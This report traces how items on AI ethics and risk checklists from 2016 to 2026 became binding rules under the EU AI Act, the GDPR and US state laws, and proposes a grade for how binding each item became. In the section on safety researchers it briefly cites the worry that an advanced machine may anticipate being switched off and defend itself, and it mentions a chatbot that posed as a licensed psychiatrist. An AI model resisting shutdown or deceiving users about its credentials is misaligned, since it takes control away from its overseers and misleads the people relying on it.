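# Which items on AI risk checklists became binding rules, 2016 to 2026

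## What AI risk checklists are and what kinds of rule they can turn into

An AI risk checklist is a published list of things that can go wrong with an AI system, or of things its makers should check before anyone relies on it. Companies, professional bodies, standards organisations and governments have published such lists since about 2016. Hardly any had legal force when they came out. Some items have since reappeared as duties in statutes, with fines for breach, while others remain advice.

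The ability to shut a system down is one checklist item that now has a counterpart in law. In July 2018 the technology publisher O'Reilly ran a short article with thirteen questions for teams working on data projects. The ninth was "Can we shut down this software in production if it is behaving badly?" The question had no legal force. Six years later the European Union adopted its AI Act. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the person overseeing one can halt it with a "stop" button or similar means. High-risk systems are those used in listed sensitive areas, such as hiring or credit, or as a safety part of a regulated product. The duty is law but does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to December 2027 for the sensitive areas and August 2028 for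 products.

In eight years, the shutdown question went from a suggestion to a statutory duty that takes effect at a future date. The drafters in Brussels may not have got the idea from O'Reilly, since emergency stops are much older than AI. An item is fairly easy to follow from list to law, but it is usually much harder to establish who borrowed it from whom.

### Oaths, checklists and their neighbours

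The O'Reilly checklist grew out of a debate about ethical oaths for data scientists. *A hippocratic oath for data science* (Eubanks, 2018) described the profession as being in a "slow-burn ethical crisis" over bots in elections and biased risk scores in criminal sentencing. That February, a group of data scientists met to draft a code of ethics. DJ Patil, former chief data scientist in the Obama White House's science office, described the meeting as the field's "Constitutional Convention".

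By July Patil was more sceptical of pledges. Patil, Mason and Loukides (2018), in *Of Oaths and Checklists*, made four complaints about them. People take an oath once and need never think about it again. Its principles are too general to act on. Doctors who meant to do no harm did a great deal of it for centuries because they did not know to wash their hands. An organisation that has endorsed an oath can also easily believe that it is behaving well. Finally, an oath does little to connect principle with practice. For example, obtaining informed consent from people across the whole internet is much harder than declaring that researchers must obtain it.

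Patil and his co-authors took their alternative from surgery. In *The Checklist Manifesto* (2009), the surgeon Atul Gawande had argued that everyone in an operating theatre knows not to leave a sponge inside the patient, that under stress people do it anyway, and that a box to tick before closing the incision nearly eliminates the mistake. Patil and his co-authors wanted the same kind of blunt "have we done this?" question for software, asked at the start of a project and again at every release. Twelve of their thirteen questions can be answered yes or no. They thought the 46 open-ended questions in the British government's Data Ethics Workbook would effectively ensure that developers did no ethical thinking at all.

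The analogy is weak because a team has to supply its own definition of "fair and representative" training data before it can check for it, whereas checking that a sponge is out requires no such definition. Patil and his co-authors conceded that a team can tick the box after a poor analysis, but replied that the team has at least gone on record. This may be the article's most important point for understanding how checklists become law, because an inspector, a judge or a customer can later compare the record with what the team actually did.

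Others doubted that voluntary pledges could do much. The US National Academies, which published a Data Science Oath in 2018, described such oaths as necessary but not sufficient. Mannell, Fordyce and Jethani (2023), in *Oaths and the ethics of automated data*, compared the histories of medicine and data science and concluded that an oath borrowed from doctors is a severely limited form of data ethics. *On the difficulty of creating a data science code of ethics*, a practitioner's article on HackerNoon, argued that codes are just words unless someone can punish the people who ignore them, and that no community of data scientists is cohesive enough to punish even its own members. The same objection applies to checklists. Unlike doctors, data scientists have no licence to lose, so a team that leaves all thirteen boxes empty faces no consequences unless a legislature, a regulator or a customer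 imposes them.

Checklists are also closely related to statements of principles, technical standards and laws. A statement of principles names values, such as fairness or transparency, but no tasks. A technical standard describes how to do a task in enough detail for an outsider to test whether someone has done it. A law attaches a penalty or other legal consequence. These categories overlap in practice. The World Economic Forum's 2016 list of nine ethical issues reads more like a set of concerns than a set of checks, and it counts as a checklist here only in the broad sense. Some checklists draw on earlier ones. Boing Boing's *Customizable ethics checklists for Big Data researchers* (2018), published three months after the O'Reilly article, presented a checklist whose makers said that article had "heavily inspired" it.

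### Soft law, binding rules and two kinds of duty

Lawyers use the term "soft law" for principles, guidelines, voluntary commitments and standards that nobody can be punished for ignoring. One example is the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group appointed by the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in 2019. The guidelines set out seven principles, including human oversight, privacy and accountability. The EU's AI Act names all seven in Recital 27 but calls them "non-binding". Recitals are the explanatory preamble to an EU law. Only the articles impose duties, according to the legal guide *All 119 EU AI Act articles*, so an item can appear in the text of a binding law and still be soft law.

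Soft law can still become the basis for binding law. In *Going Beyond the Law or Back Again?*, Poe traced the European case from the Commission's 2018 AI strategy, through the 2019 guidelines and a 2020 white paper, to the proposed AI Act of 2021, whose minimum requirements for high-risk systems drew on the expert group's work. During that period, the European Parliament remarked that ethical principles are only efficient where they are also "enshrined in law". Poe worried that the process blurred ethics and law, so that a company might not know whether compliance took only a legal analysis or an ethical one as well. The EU's choice of binding law was unusual. Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, observed that regulators around the world had mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations.

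A binding rule is a duty in a statute, regulation, court order or contract whose breach has legal consequences. There are two kinds, and the difference between them matters for nearly every checklist item.

A procedural duty requires someone to do or publish something, such as a test, a notice or a report, whatever the result. The AI Act's article on AI literacy, meaning staff's understanding of the AI they work with, now imposes a purely procedural duty. It used to require companies to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. Under the article as amended by the Digital Omnibus, they must "take measures to support" literacy but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. A company that runs a sensible course therefore complies even if some staff learn nothing from it.

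An outcome duty is a duty to reach or avoid a result, and the usual example is a duty to prevent discrimination. A 2024 Colorado statute on high-risk AI combined paperwork with a duty of reasonable care to protect people from discrimination, so there is some basis for describing it as either an outcome duty or a procedural one. In April 2026 the US Justice Department challenged the outcome part in court, objecting that it required AI companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact, which is the harm done when a system that looks neutral treats one group worse than another. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) summarised the same statute as a requirement to disclose certain information, which is a procedural duty.

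### How a concern comes to bind someone

The most visible way for a checklist item to become binding is through a new statute, like the AI Act. Legislatures often give an agency the power to fill in a statute's details with its own rules. Those rules can narrow a duty as well as add one. For example, the Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to adopt rules by August 2027 that may limit some AI Act requirements for products where older safety laws already protect people equally well.

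Some concerns need no new law. Pennsylvania's attorney general used existing law to sue a chatbot operator because its bot had presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist (Addicting Info, *Who gets to regulate AI?*, 2026). Courts can also create duties by interpreting existing laws broadly. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision under data protection law. This brought companies that produce scores under rules they had thought were for lenders. Courts can also take duties away, as a federal court did when it blocked parts of a Montana law on election deepfakes.

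A legislature can also require an audit, so that an outsider checks a company's claims. Illinois lawmakers did this in 2026 with a bill on large AI developers. According to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report, the developers must hire an independent auditor to review whether they are following their own safety policies. Because the company writes the policies it is audited against, the audit is limited in what it can catch.

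The last route is a contract. A hospital or ministry can write a checklist item into its purchase terms, and a seller that fails to deliver it is in breach even if no AI statute exists. A statute can also require a written agreement, as Article 25 of the AI Act does for a company that supplies a model or component for someone else's high-risk system. The agreement must set out what information, technical access and help the supplier will provide, and the Digital Omnibus made breaches of this article subject to fines.

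### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sorts AI mainly by use and attaches heavier duties to riskier uses. Article 5 bans some practices. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and, most recently, AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent. High-risk systems, such as those that sort CVs, score exams or score credit, are legal but must meet many requirements under Chapter III, including ones on data quality, documentation, human oversight and cybersecurity. Article 50 sets transparency rules, for example on marking synthetic images and text. Chapter V covers general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build their products. Most AI falls into none of these groups and carries few duties.

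The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it professionally. It applies to companies outside Europe if they sell there or if people in the EU use the output of their systems, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It does not cover military systems, systems built solely for scientific research or purely personal use. National authorities share enforcement with the AI Office, a part of the Commission, which must publish its decisions on breaches along with the companies' names and any penalties.

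### The GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, is the EU's law on personal data and is older than most of the checklists. The EU adopted it in April 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. Anyone who processes personal data needs a legal ground, such as consent, and must keep the data secure. People can see the data organisations hold on them, and they have some protection against important decisions made entirely by machines. Riskier processing requires a written impact assessment beforehand. National data protection authorities enforce the law with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

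The GDPR took effect about two months before the O'Reilly checklist appeared in July 2018, so the checklist's questions on consent and data security covered things that European law already regulated in some form. The AI Act leaves the GDPR almost unchanged, but it allows companies, under strict safeguards, to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, where they cannot detect and correct bias without it.

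### The American mix

The United States has no general AI statute. Federal agencies apply older consumer protection and civil rights laws to AI, and broader bills have stalled in Congress, so most new duties come from the states. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reports that California has enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state. Since January 2026, California's law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation.

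The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. In 2025 House Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to challenge burdensome state laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal grants. An executive order directs the federal government's own work and cannot void a state statute, so the administration has to go to court. When Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the Colorado statute in April 2026, the Justice Department joined the suit. This was apparently its first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, as Proskauer's *Federal government intervenes in case seeking to invalidate Colorado AI law* noted. In May, before the statute had taken effect, Colorado replaced it with a narrower one built mostly on notices,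 explanations and human review, and the litigation continues.

### Timeline, 2016 to December 2026

The dates given here for when parts of the AI Act start to apply come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | List or law |
|---|---|
| April 2016 | GDPR adopted |
| October 2016 | World Economic Forum, nine ethical issues in AI |
| May 2018 | GDPR applies |
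| July 2018 | O'Reilly checklist, thirteen questions |
| April 2019 | EU expert group, *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*; Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making |
| May 2019 | Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), AI Principles |
| April 2021 | AI Act proposed |
| December 2021 | New York City, Local Law 144 |
| January 2023 | US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), AI Risk Management Framework |
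| May 2024 | Colorado, SB 24-205 |
| August 2024 | AI Act in force |
| February 2025 | AI Act: first prohibitions apply |
| August 2025 | AI Act: general-purpose model rules apply |
| September 2025 | California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act |
| December 2025 | US Executive Order 14365 |
| May 2026 | Colorado, SB 26-189 |
| July 2026 | Digital Omnibus on AI |
| August 2026 | AI Act: transparency rules apply |
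| December 2026 | AI Act: new prohibitions apply |

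## Choosing the lists and counting what they repeat

By early 2018, Jessica Fjeld, a researcher at Harvard, felt that a new set of AI principles appeared "every other day", according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020). Nobody can check which items in all of these documents became law, so a researcher has to choose a sample, and the choice partly determines the answer. Engineers' checklists consist mostly of questions about data, bias and consent, while ethicists' essays also cover loneliness, lost skills and the rights of robots. A researcher who starts with the essays will probably find that fewer items became law.

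Two short lists, one of worries and one of checks, are good test cases because legislatures have had time to act on both.

### The nine issues and the thirteen questions

Julia Bossmann set out the worries in the World Economic Forum's *Top 9 ethical issues in artificial intelligence* (2016). The World Economic Forum's author page describes Bossmann as a vice-president of the Foresight Institute, a think tank on future technologies, with a degree in neuroscience and psychology. These are the nine issues:

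1. Unemployment: what will truck drivers and office workers do if machines take their jobs?
2. Inequality: who gets the wealth if companies need few workers and the revenue goes to their owners?
3. Humanity: how do bots that pass for people, and software that holds our attention, change how we behave?
4. Artificial stupidity: how can we guard against mistakes in situations that training did not cover?
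5. Racist robots: how can we remove bias, such as that of software for predicting future criminals?
6. Security: how can we keep AI out of the hands of people who would use it to do damage?
7. Evil genies: what if a system carries out an instruction in a disastrous way, for example by ending cancer through killing everyone?
8. Singularity: how could people control a system more intelligent than they are?
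9. Robot rights: could a machine suffer, and what legal status should it then have?

The Forum published the article with a note that the views were the author's alone, so calling it the Forum's list overstates its backing. A software team could check for some of the listed problems, such as mistakes and bias, before a release, but it has little control over how a country distributes its wealth.

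All thirteen questions in the O'Reilly checklist of July 2018 are addressed to such a team. The checklist was partly a compilation, since its authors thought it covered most of what they had seen in earlier data oaths. Later that year it inspired deon, a small program that adds a file of ethics questions to a data science project. DrivenData's *An ethics checklist for data scientists* gives deon's default list of 21 items, in five stages from collecting data to deployment. The table shows the O'Reilly questions, slightly shortened, and the deon item closest to each.

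| No. | O'Reilly question | Closest deon item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Have we listed the ways people could attack or abuse this technology? | Unintended use |
| 2 | Have we tested whether our training data is fair and representative? | Dataset bias |
| 3 | Do we understand where bias in our data could come from? | Collection bias |
| 4 | Does our team have a diversity of opinions, backgrounds and ways of thinking? | Missing perspectives (consulting outsiders) |
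| 5 | What kind of consent do we need from users? | Informed consent |
| 6 | Do we have a way of collecting that consent? | Informed consent |
| 7 | Have we explained clearly what users are agreeing to? | Informed consent |
| 8 | Do we have a means of redress for people whom the results harm? | Redress |
| 9 | Can we shut the software down in production if it behaves badly? | Roll back |
| 10 | Have we tested for fairness across user groups? | Fairness across groups |
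| 11 | Have we tested whether error rates differ between user groups? | Fairness across groups |
| 12 | Do we monitor for model drift, so that the software stays fair? | Monitoring and evaluation |
| 13 | Do we have a plan to protect user data? | Data security |

Model drift is a system's gradual loss of accuracy as the world becomes less like its training data. Five of the thirteen questions are about bias or fairness (2, 3, 10, 11 and 12), three are about consent and two are about security. Team diversity, redress and shutdown get one question each.

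Deon merges the three consent questions into one and replaces team diversity with consulting the communities that a project affects. It also adds eleven items with no close counterpart in the O'Reilly article. Two limit the exposure of personal data, one during collection and the other during analysis. The rest cover collecting data on race or gender to test for bias later, deleting data on request, setting a date for deleting the remaining data, honest charts, reproducible analysis, variables that stand in for a protected trait, the choice of metrics, explaining decisions, and telling people about a model's limits. Deon's label for deletion on request, "right to be forgotten", also appears in the GDPR. The GDPR already applied when deon came out, so in this case the law probably influenced the checklist.

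Unusually, DrivenData requires anyone who proposes a new item to supply a published example, from a journal or the press, in which neglecting it led to concrete harm. Articles about potential harm do not count. The rule keeps the list short and ensures that each item has some evidence behind it, but it also limits the list to harms that have already been documented, so nobody could have added the singularity or robot rights in 2018.

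### Lists from standards bodies and governments

The longer and more official lists vary widely in form. The Asilomar AI Principles came out of a January 2017 conference in California organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. The 23 principles total about 650 words. Five deal with research, thirteen with ethics and values, and five with longer-term issues, including superintelligence and systems that improve themselves.

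*Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineers' association IEEE, is at the other extreme. About 250 people contributed to its second draft in December 2017, and the finished 2019 edition has more than 108,000 words. Its eight general principles are human rights, well-being, people's control over their data, effectiveness, transparency, accountability, awareness of misuse, and competence.

The EU expert group's guidelines of April 2019 set seven requirements, which cover:

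- human control over AI systems
- safety and resistance to errors and attacks
- privacy and the quality of data
- openness about how a system works
- fair treatment and access for everyone
- effects on society and the environment
- responsibility for the results

In July 2020 the group turned these into the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, a set of questions developers can use to assess their own systems. It is similar in form to the O'Reilly checklist but has far more questions. The OECD's principles of May 2019 cover similar topics under five headings: inclusive growth and well-being; human rights, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Because governments adopted them, they carry more political weight than a company's principles, but they are not binding.

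NIST, the US standards agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The voluntary framework describes a process more than a set of values. An organisation assigns responsibilities ("govern"), identifies the harms a system could do ("map"), tests for them ("measure") and decides what to do about them ("manage"). A companion profile on generative AI followed in July 2024 and lists twelve risks, including confidently stated falsehoods, help with making chemical or biological weapons, abusive sexual images, and breaches of intellectual property. Neither Bossmann's nine issues nor the thirteen O'Reilly questions include confidently stated falsehoods or synthetic images, so a sample that stops in 2018 will miss much of what legislators later worked on.

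### What the counts found

Several groups of researchers have collected lists like these and counted what recurs. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, went through four web pages of links to guidelines, then searched Google for six phrases and followed the first 200 results for each. They also checked the references of everything they found. By 23 April 2019 they had 84 documents. They tagged the passages on ethics and grouped the tags into eleven principles. No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, privacy in 47, sustainability in 14 and solidarity in six.

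*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020), the smaller study, sorted 47 principles from 36 documents into eight themes. Fairness appeared in every document, privacy and accountability each appeared in 97%, and human control of technology appeared in 69%.

In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2020) chose 22 guidelines that had been prominent in international debate and recorded which of 22 issues each discussed. Privacy and fairness each appeared in 18 guidelines, accountability in 17, and protecting whistleblowers in only three. Hagendorff noticed that the most common issues were those for which engineers had or were developing technical fixes, such as tools for measuring bias.

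Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023) conducted the largest of these reviews, *Worldwide AI ethics*. They merged two public inventories, searched for more, and ended up with 200 documents from 37 countries, which they sorted into 17 groups of principles. They found that about 98% of the documents proposed soft law and only 4.5% proposed legally binding rules (a document could do both). This is partly because most of the documents came from bodies with no power to make law, but even among government documents, only 18.7% proposed binding rules. Nearly two-thirds of the sample dates from 2017 to 2019, before the EU had proposed its AI Act, so the low share comes from a period when governments mostly preferred guidelines.

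*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) extended this kind of counting from principles to risks. Its team, based mainly at MIT, maintains a public database that began with 43 classifications of AI risk and had 65 by March 2025. The database contains 1,612 entries in seven domains and 24 subdomains. The average document covers eight subdomains, and none covers all 24. AI welfare and rights, Bossmann's ninth issue, appears in 3% of documents.

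| Study | Documents | Themes | Most common themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 11 | Transparency 87%, fairness 81% |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | 8 | Fairness 100%, privacy 97%, accountability 97% |
| Hagendorff | 22 | 22 | Privacy 82%, fairness 82% |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | 17 | Transparency, reliability (78%), fairness |
| Slattery and colleagues | 65 | 24 | Unfair discrimination 63%, privacy leaks 59% |

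Fairness ranks at or near the top of every count. *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, a comparison of the earlier reviews, found that fairness was the only principle all of them treated as central. Other results vary more between studies. Privacy appears in 56% of the documents in one study and 97% in another, a gap so large that it seems to come from how the studies were done.

Some of it comes from how researchers choose documents. Hagendorff left out most company policies, anything more than five years old, and guidelines on big data, which would exclude the O'Reilly checklist. Corrêa and colleagues objected that a study of what the world thinks should not filter by popularity, and they restored documents on data science and robotics. Their sample also has gaps. They could read five languages, none of them Chinese, and found one document from Africa, although 17 of the African Union's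 55 members had data protection laws by a count they cite. A researcher who looks only at guidelines will miss countries that passed laws without issuing guidelines first.

How common a principle is also depends on when the documents were written. According to Corrêa and colleagues, transparency was not among the ten most common principles in documents from 2014, but by 2018 it was the most common.

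Counting risks by document instead of by entry can reverse their ranking. In the MIT database, toxic content makes up 8% of all entries and unfair discrimination 6%, but discrimination appears in 63% of the documents and toxic content in only 33%. Some authors divide toxic content into many small risks, which raises its share of entries. The share of documents is probably the better measure for tracing items into law, because it is closer to the number of groups of authors who independently thought an item worth including.

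None of these figures measures whether anyone follows the lists. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) cites an experiment in which McNamara and colleagues presented ethical dilemmas from software work to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The researchers found no evidence that the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, influenced the participants' decisions.

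### When authors copy

Lists of AI risks are not always compiled independently. In October 2022, six years after Bossmann's article, Forbes ran a piece on the top nine ethical issues in AI. An excerpt posted on the forum of CompTIA, a technology trade association, opens with the same issues as Bossmann's article, in the same order, and also mentions Elon Musk's self-driving trucks arriving "within the next decade". In the Forbes version, Bossmann's question about how to distribute the wealth that machines create became a question about how to distribute it equitably. A researcher who included both articles would count each shared issue twice, and the second count would add almost no information.

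*AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) merged six existing sets of principles, including the Asilomar and IEEE ones, into five principles. Four are the standard principles of medical ethics (do good, avoid harm, respect autonomy, be just), and the fifth is that people should be able to understand an AI system and hold someone accountable for it. Merging them was sensible, and Floridi and colleagues were open about it. But the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues counted include the merged list and all six of its sources. Effy Vayena was an author of both *AI4People* and the Jobin paper.

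Hagendorff's sample of 22 includes four annual reports from the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, and two versions of the IEEE document, so it represents at most 18 issuers. Counting an issuer more than once hardly affects the totals for common items but can greatly change those for rare ones. The paper's preprint, Hagendorff (2019), *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, covered 21 guidelines, and the published version added AI Now's 2019 report. Mentions of AI's hidden costs, such as energy use and poorly paid data labelling, rose from one to two, both from AI Now. The share of women among the guidelines' known authors rose from 37% to 42%. Later writers have mixed up the versions. Corrêa and colleagues describe a sample of 21 and report privacy at 77%, but the published table gives 18 of 22, or 82%.

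One remedy is to sort documents into families and count each family once. A family includes all editions of a text, its close copies and any list that mainly merges others. Deciding where one family ends and another begins takes judgement. The O'Reilly checklist and deon belong together on consent and shutdown, but deon's item on explaining decisions does not come from the O'Reilly checklist and should be counted separately. Copying is also weak evidence of a different kind, since people tend to copy what they find useful, and a government that adopts someone else's wording has at least decided to endorse it.

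### When one word covers several demands

Every count depends on someone deciding which passages are about the same thing. Jobin and colleagues put consent under freedom and autonomy, a principle they found in 34 of 84 documents. Corrêa and colleagues put informed consent under privacy, for which they collected 137 descriptions from 200 documents. The three O'Reilly questions on consent would therefore count towards a minority concern in the first study and a majority concern in the second.

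Fairness is an even looser category. In the study by Jobin and colleagues, it covers freedom from bias, access for disabled people, the right to challenge a decision, redress, and a fair distribution of AI's benefits. One New Zealand document quoted by Corrêa and colleagues defines fairness as not unjustly harming people, while the Internet Society defines it as creating economic opportunities for everyone. A company could meet the first definition by testing its product carefully, but meeting the second would take much more than testing.

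Even on narrow questions about fairness, a system can pass one test and fail another. A hiring program may select men and women at equal rates, which would satisfy one reading of O'Reilly's tenth question, and still wrongly reject far more qualified women than qualified men, which the eleventh question is meant to catch. A law that requires only equal selection rates has therefore not adopted the eleventh question.

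People who agree on a principle often disagree about who should act on it. On transparency, Jobin and colleagues found that data protection offices and non-profits mainly proposed audits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions, which usually don't give outsiders the access that an audit does. *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics* (Reinhardt, 2022) similarly found an apparent consensus that AI should be trustworthy, but much less clarity about what that entails.

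Each principle has to be broken down into acts before we can look for it in a statute. For "fairness", for example, we can check whether a law requires someone to test error rates by group or gives a rejected applicant a way to appeal. The O'Reilly questions need little of this work because they already describe acts. Bossmann's issues need a lot, and two people might reasonably break them down differently.

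### When only the successful lists are remembered

Someone choosing lists in 2026 already knows which items became law. Authors quote an old checklist more readily if its warnings came true, and search engines probably rank lists higher if people still quote them. Forgotten lists may have been full of concerns that never led to rules. A sample of famous lists would then exaggerate how often checklist items become law, much as a study of surviving companies exaggerates how well companies do.

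One protection is to sample from an inventory completed before anyone knew which items would become binding. The 84 documents of Jobin and colleagues suit this because their search ended two years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Neither Bossmann's article nor the O'Reilly checklist is among the 84, so both are better for illustrating how an item becomes a binding rule than for estimating how many do. That percentage is better estimated from lists drawn at random from an older inventory.

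It also helps to follow every item on a chosen list, including those that now look odd. Bossmann's list is useful because it includes robot rights and evil genies as well as bias. If a researcher quietly drops the first two as unserious, the share of items that became binding rules rises only because the list is shorter.

### Engineers, ethicists and safety researchers

*Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, by Brian Patrick Green, director of technology ethics at a Californian university centre, is a fair example of an ethicist's list. The list grew from ten areas in 2017 to sixteen issues. It includes bias, malicious use and privacy, but most of the other issues have no counterpart in the O'Reilly questions. Green worries that people who hand moral decisions to machines will get worse at making them, just as pilots who always use the autopilot would lose their flying skills. Other entries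 include addiction, dependency, loneliness and the effect on the human spirit. Philosophers' priorities are even further from a release checklist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* has main headings on machine consciousness and moral status but none on consent or data security.

Engineers leave such things out because they cannot check them before a release. A team can test error rates in that time, but it cannot find out whether its product will make a society lonelier. The omission reflects a limit of checklists, and engineers may still consider the question important.

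Safety researchers, who study how advanced systems could escape human control, care about a third set of problems. In the MIT database, 48% of documents mention AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. The reviews of ethics guidelines give a different impression. Corrêa and colleagues classed about 2% of their documents as concerned only with long-term impacts, though another 52% covered both long-term and short-term ones. Hagendorff wrote that the guidelines did not discuss artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across the board, and suggested that this was because most of their authors were computer scientists rather than philosophers. That is hard to reconcile with the sample, which includes the Asilomar principles, which have a section on superintelligence, and OpenAI's charter, which is entirely about artificial general intelligence. Hagendorff's table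 had no row for the subject, so no guideline could be counted as covering it.

Even when engineers and safety researchers name the same problem, they often mean different things by it. The O'Reilly checklist called for a way for teams to switch off software that misbehaves, and assumed the switch would work. Bossmann had written two years earlier that people cannot rely on "pulling the plug", because a sufficiently advanced machine may anticipate the attempt and defend itself. A requirement to install a stop button addresses the first concern but not the second.

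## Grading how binding an item became

The AI Act's stop-button requirement has been part of EU law since August 2024, but no regulator can fine a company for ignoring it until December 2027. A scale from 0 to 4 can describe that position more exactly than the labels "binding" and "voluntary".

| Grade | Meaning | Evidence a grader needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Absent | Nothing outside the list that raised the item |
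| 1 | Named only in soft law | A guideline, standard, voluntary commitment or preamble |
| 2 | Adopted as a binding rule, not yet applicable | A final text with a start date in the future |
| 3 | Applicable | A start date that has passed, and no court order suspending the rule |
| 4 | Applied | A published enforcement act, official audit or court ruling that applies the rule to someone |

An item often appears in several laws, and its grade is the highest it has reached in any of them. This makes the scale generous, since one city's ordinance could raise an item to 3. Each grade therefore needs a note on how closely the rule matches what the list called for, and another on which places, sectors and sizes of firm the rule covers.

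The notes also record changes that do not affect an item's grade. For example, an item on staff training is graded 3 because the AI Act's article on AI literacy has applied since February 2025. The Digital Omnibus later weakened that article, so it now matches the item less closely, but the grade is still 3.

Grade 4 depends on publication. Regulators sometimes settle cases privately, so a few items at 3 may really belong at 4.

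### Five tests, in order

1. Find the operative text, meaning the article or section that imposes the duty. A preamble, press release or summary is not enough.
2. Find who owes the duty: a developer, its customer or a public body.
3. Find the date from which the duty applies. It is often later than the date on which the law enters into force.
4. Find the penalty or other legal consequence.
5. Look for a published case in which an authority or court has used the rule.

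An item scores above 1 only if it has an operative text, someone who owes the duty, and a consequence for breach. The start date then determines whether it scores 2 or 3, and a published use raises a 3 to a 4.

Many statements in a statute impose no operative duty. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) split the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, Articles 8 to 15, into 111 single statements. They dropped the four in Article 8, which only tells companies to meet the articles that follow. They also dropped seven that use "may" to grant a permission, six whose subject is the Commission, a certification body or the Act itself, and seven that only introduce a list, which left 87 duties.

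Permissions are easy to mistake for requirements. For example, the Digital Omnibus allows companies to use sensitive data to check ordinary AI systems for bias, but states that this "does not create any obligation" to check.

The grade for a whole industry can depend on who owes the duty. The Omnibus removed machinery from the AI Act's direct high-risk requirements and requires the Commission to add corresponding ones to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by August 2028. Until the Commission does so, this requirement binds the Commission but not a company that makes robot arms. A strict grader would therefore put the AI Act's items at 1 for machinery, though they remain at 2 for toys or medical devices.

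### The AI Act's high-risk duties

The high-risk duties pass most of these tests easily. They are set out in numbered articles. Many of those articles set requirements for a system without saying who must meet them, but Article 16 makes the provider responsible. Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is whichever is lower, and the Omnibus extended this lower limit to somewhat larger companies that it calls small mid-caps.

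Most of the duties are procedural. Schnitzer and colleagues classed 40 of the 87 as process duties, such as running a risk management system, and 20 as documentation duties. The other 27 directly address a risk specific to AI, such as biased training data or people trusting a machine too readily. All 18 duties in the article on risk management are process duties, because the Act mostly leaves providers to identify the risks.

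These items stay at 2 because of their start date. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the listed sensitive areas and a year later for products. In November 2025 the Commission published a package of simplifications. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the Omnibus as the part of that package that deals with AI. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, and moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Schnitzer and colleagues still give the old dates because they worked from the law as of May 2026. Each grade should therefore include the date it was checked.

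Other parts of the same Act have different grades. According to the European Commission, eight of the nine bans took effect in February 2025, so each has a grade of 3 or higher.

The preamble to the Digital Omnibus gives two main reasons for the delay. Technical standards and guidance were late, and the national authorities meant to supervise companies were set up late. The legislators concluded that keeping the original date would have raised compliance costs too much.

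The standards matter because the Act's wording is often general. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure. Harmonised standards are European technical standards that fill in such details. Once the EU's Official Journal has cited a standard, companies that follow it are presumed to comply. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service. The first standard, which came out in October 2026, covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its own work. The others were still in development. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. It directs companies to a code of practice instead, which gives no presumption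 of compliance.

The Commission had proposed tying the new dates to the readiness of the standards, but the final law has fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. Fixed dates make it easier to predict when the grade will rise. However, unless the EU legislates again, the duties will start in December 2027 even if most of the standards are still missing. According to the preamble, the Commission should have supporting measures in place "in due time", but this does not bind the Commission to a date.

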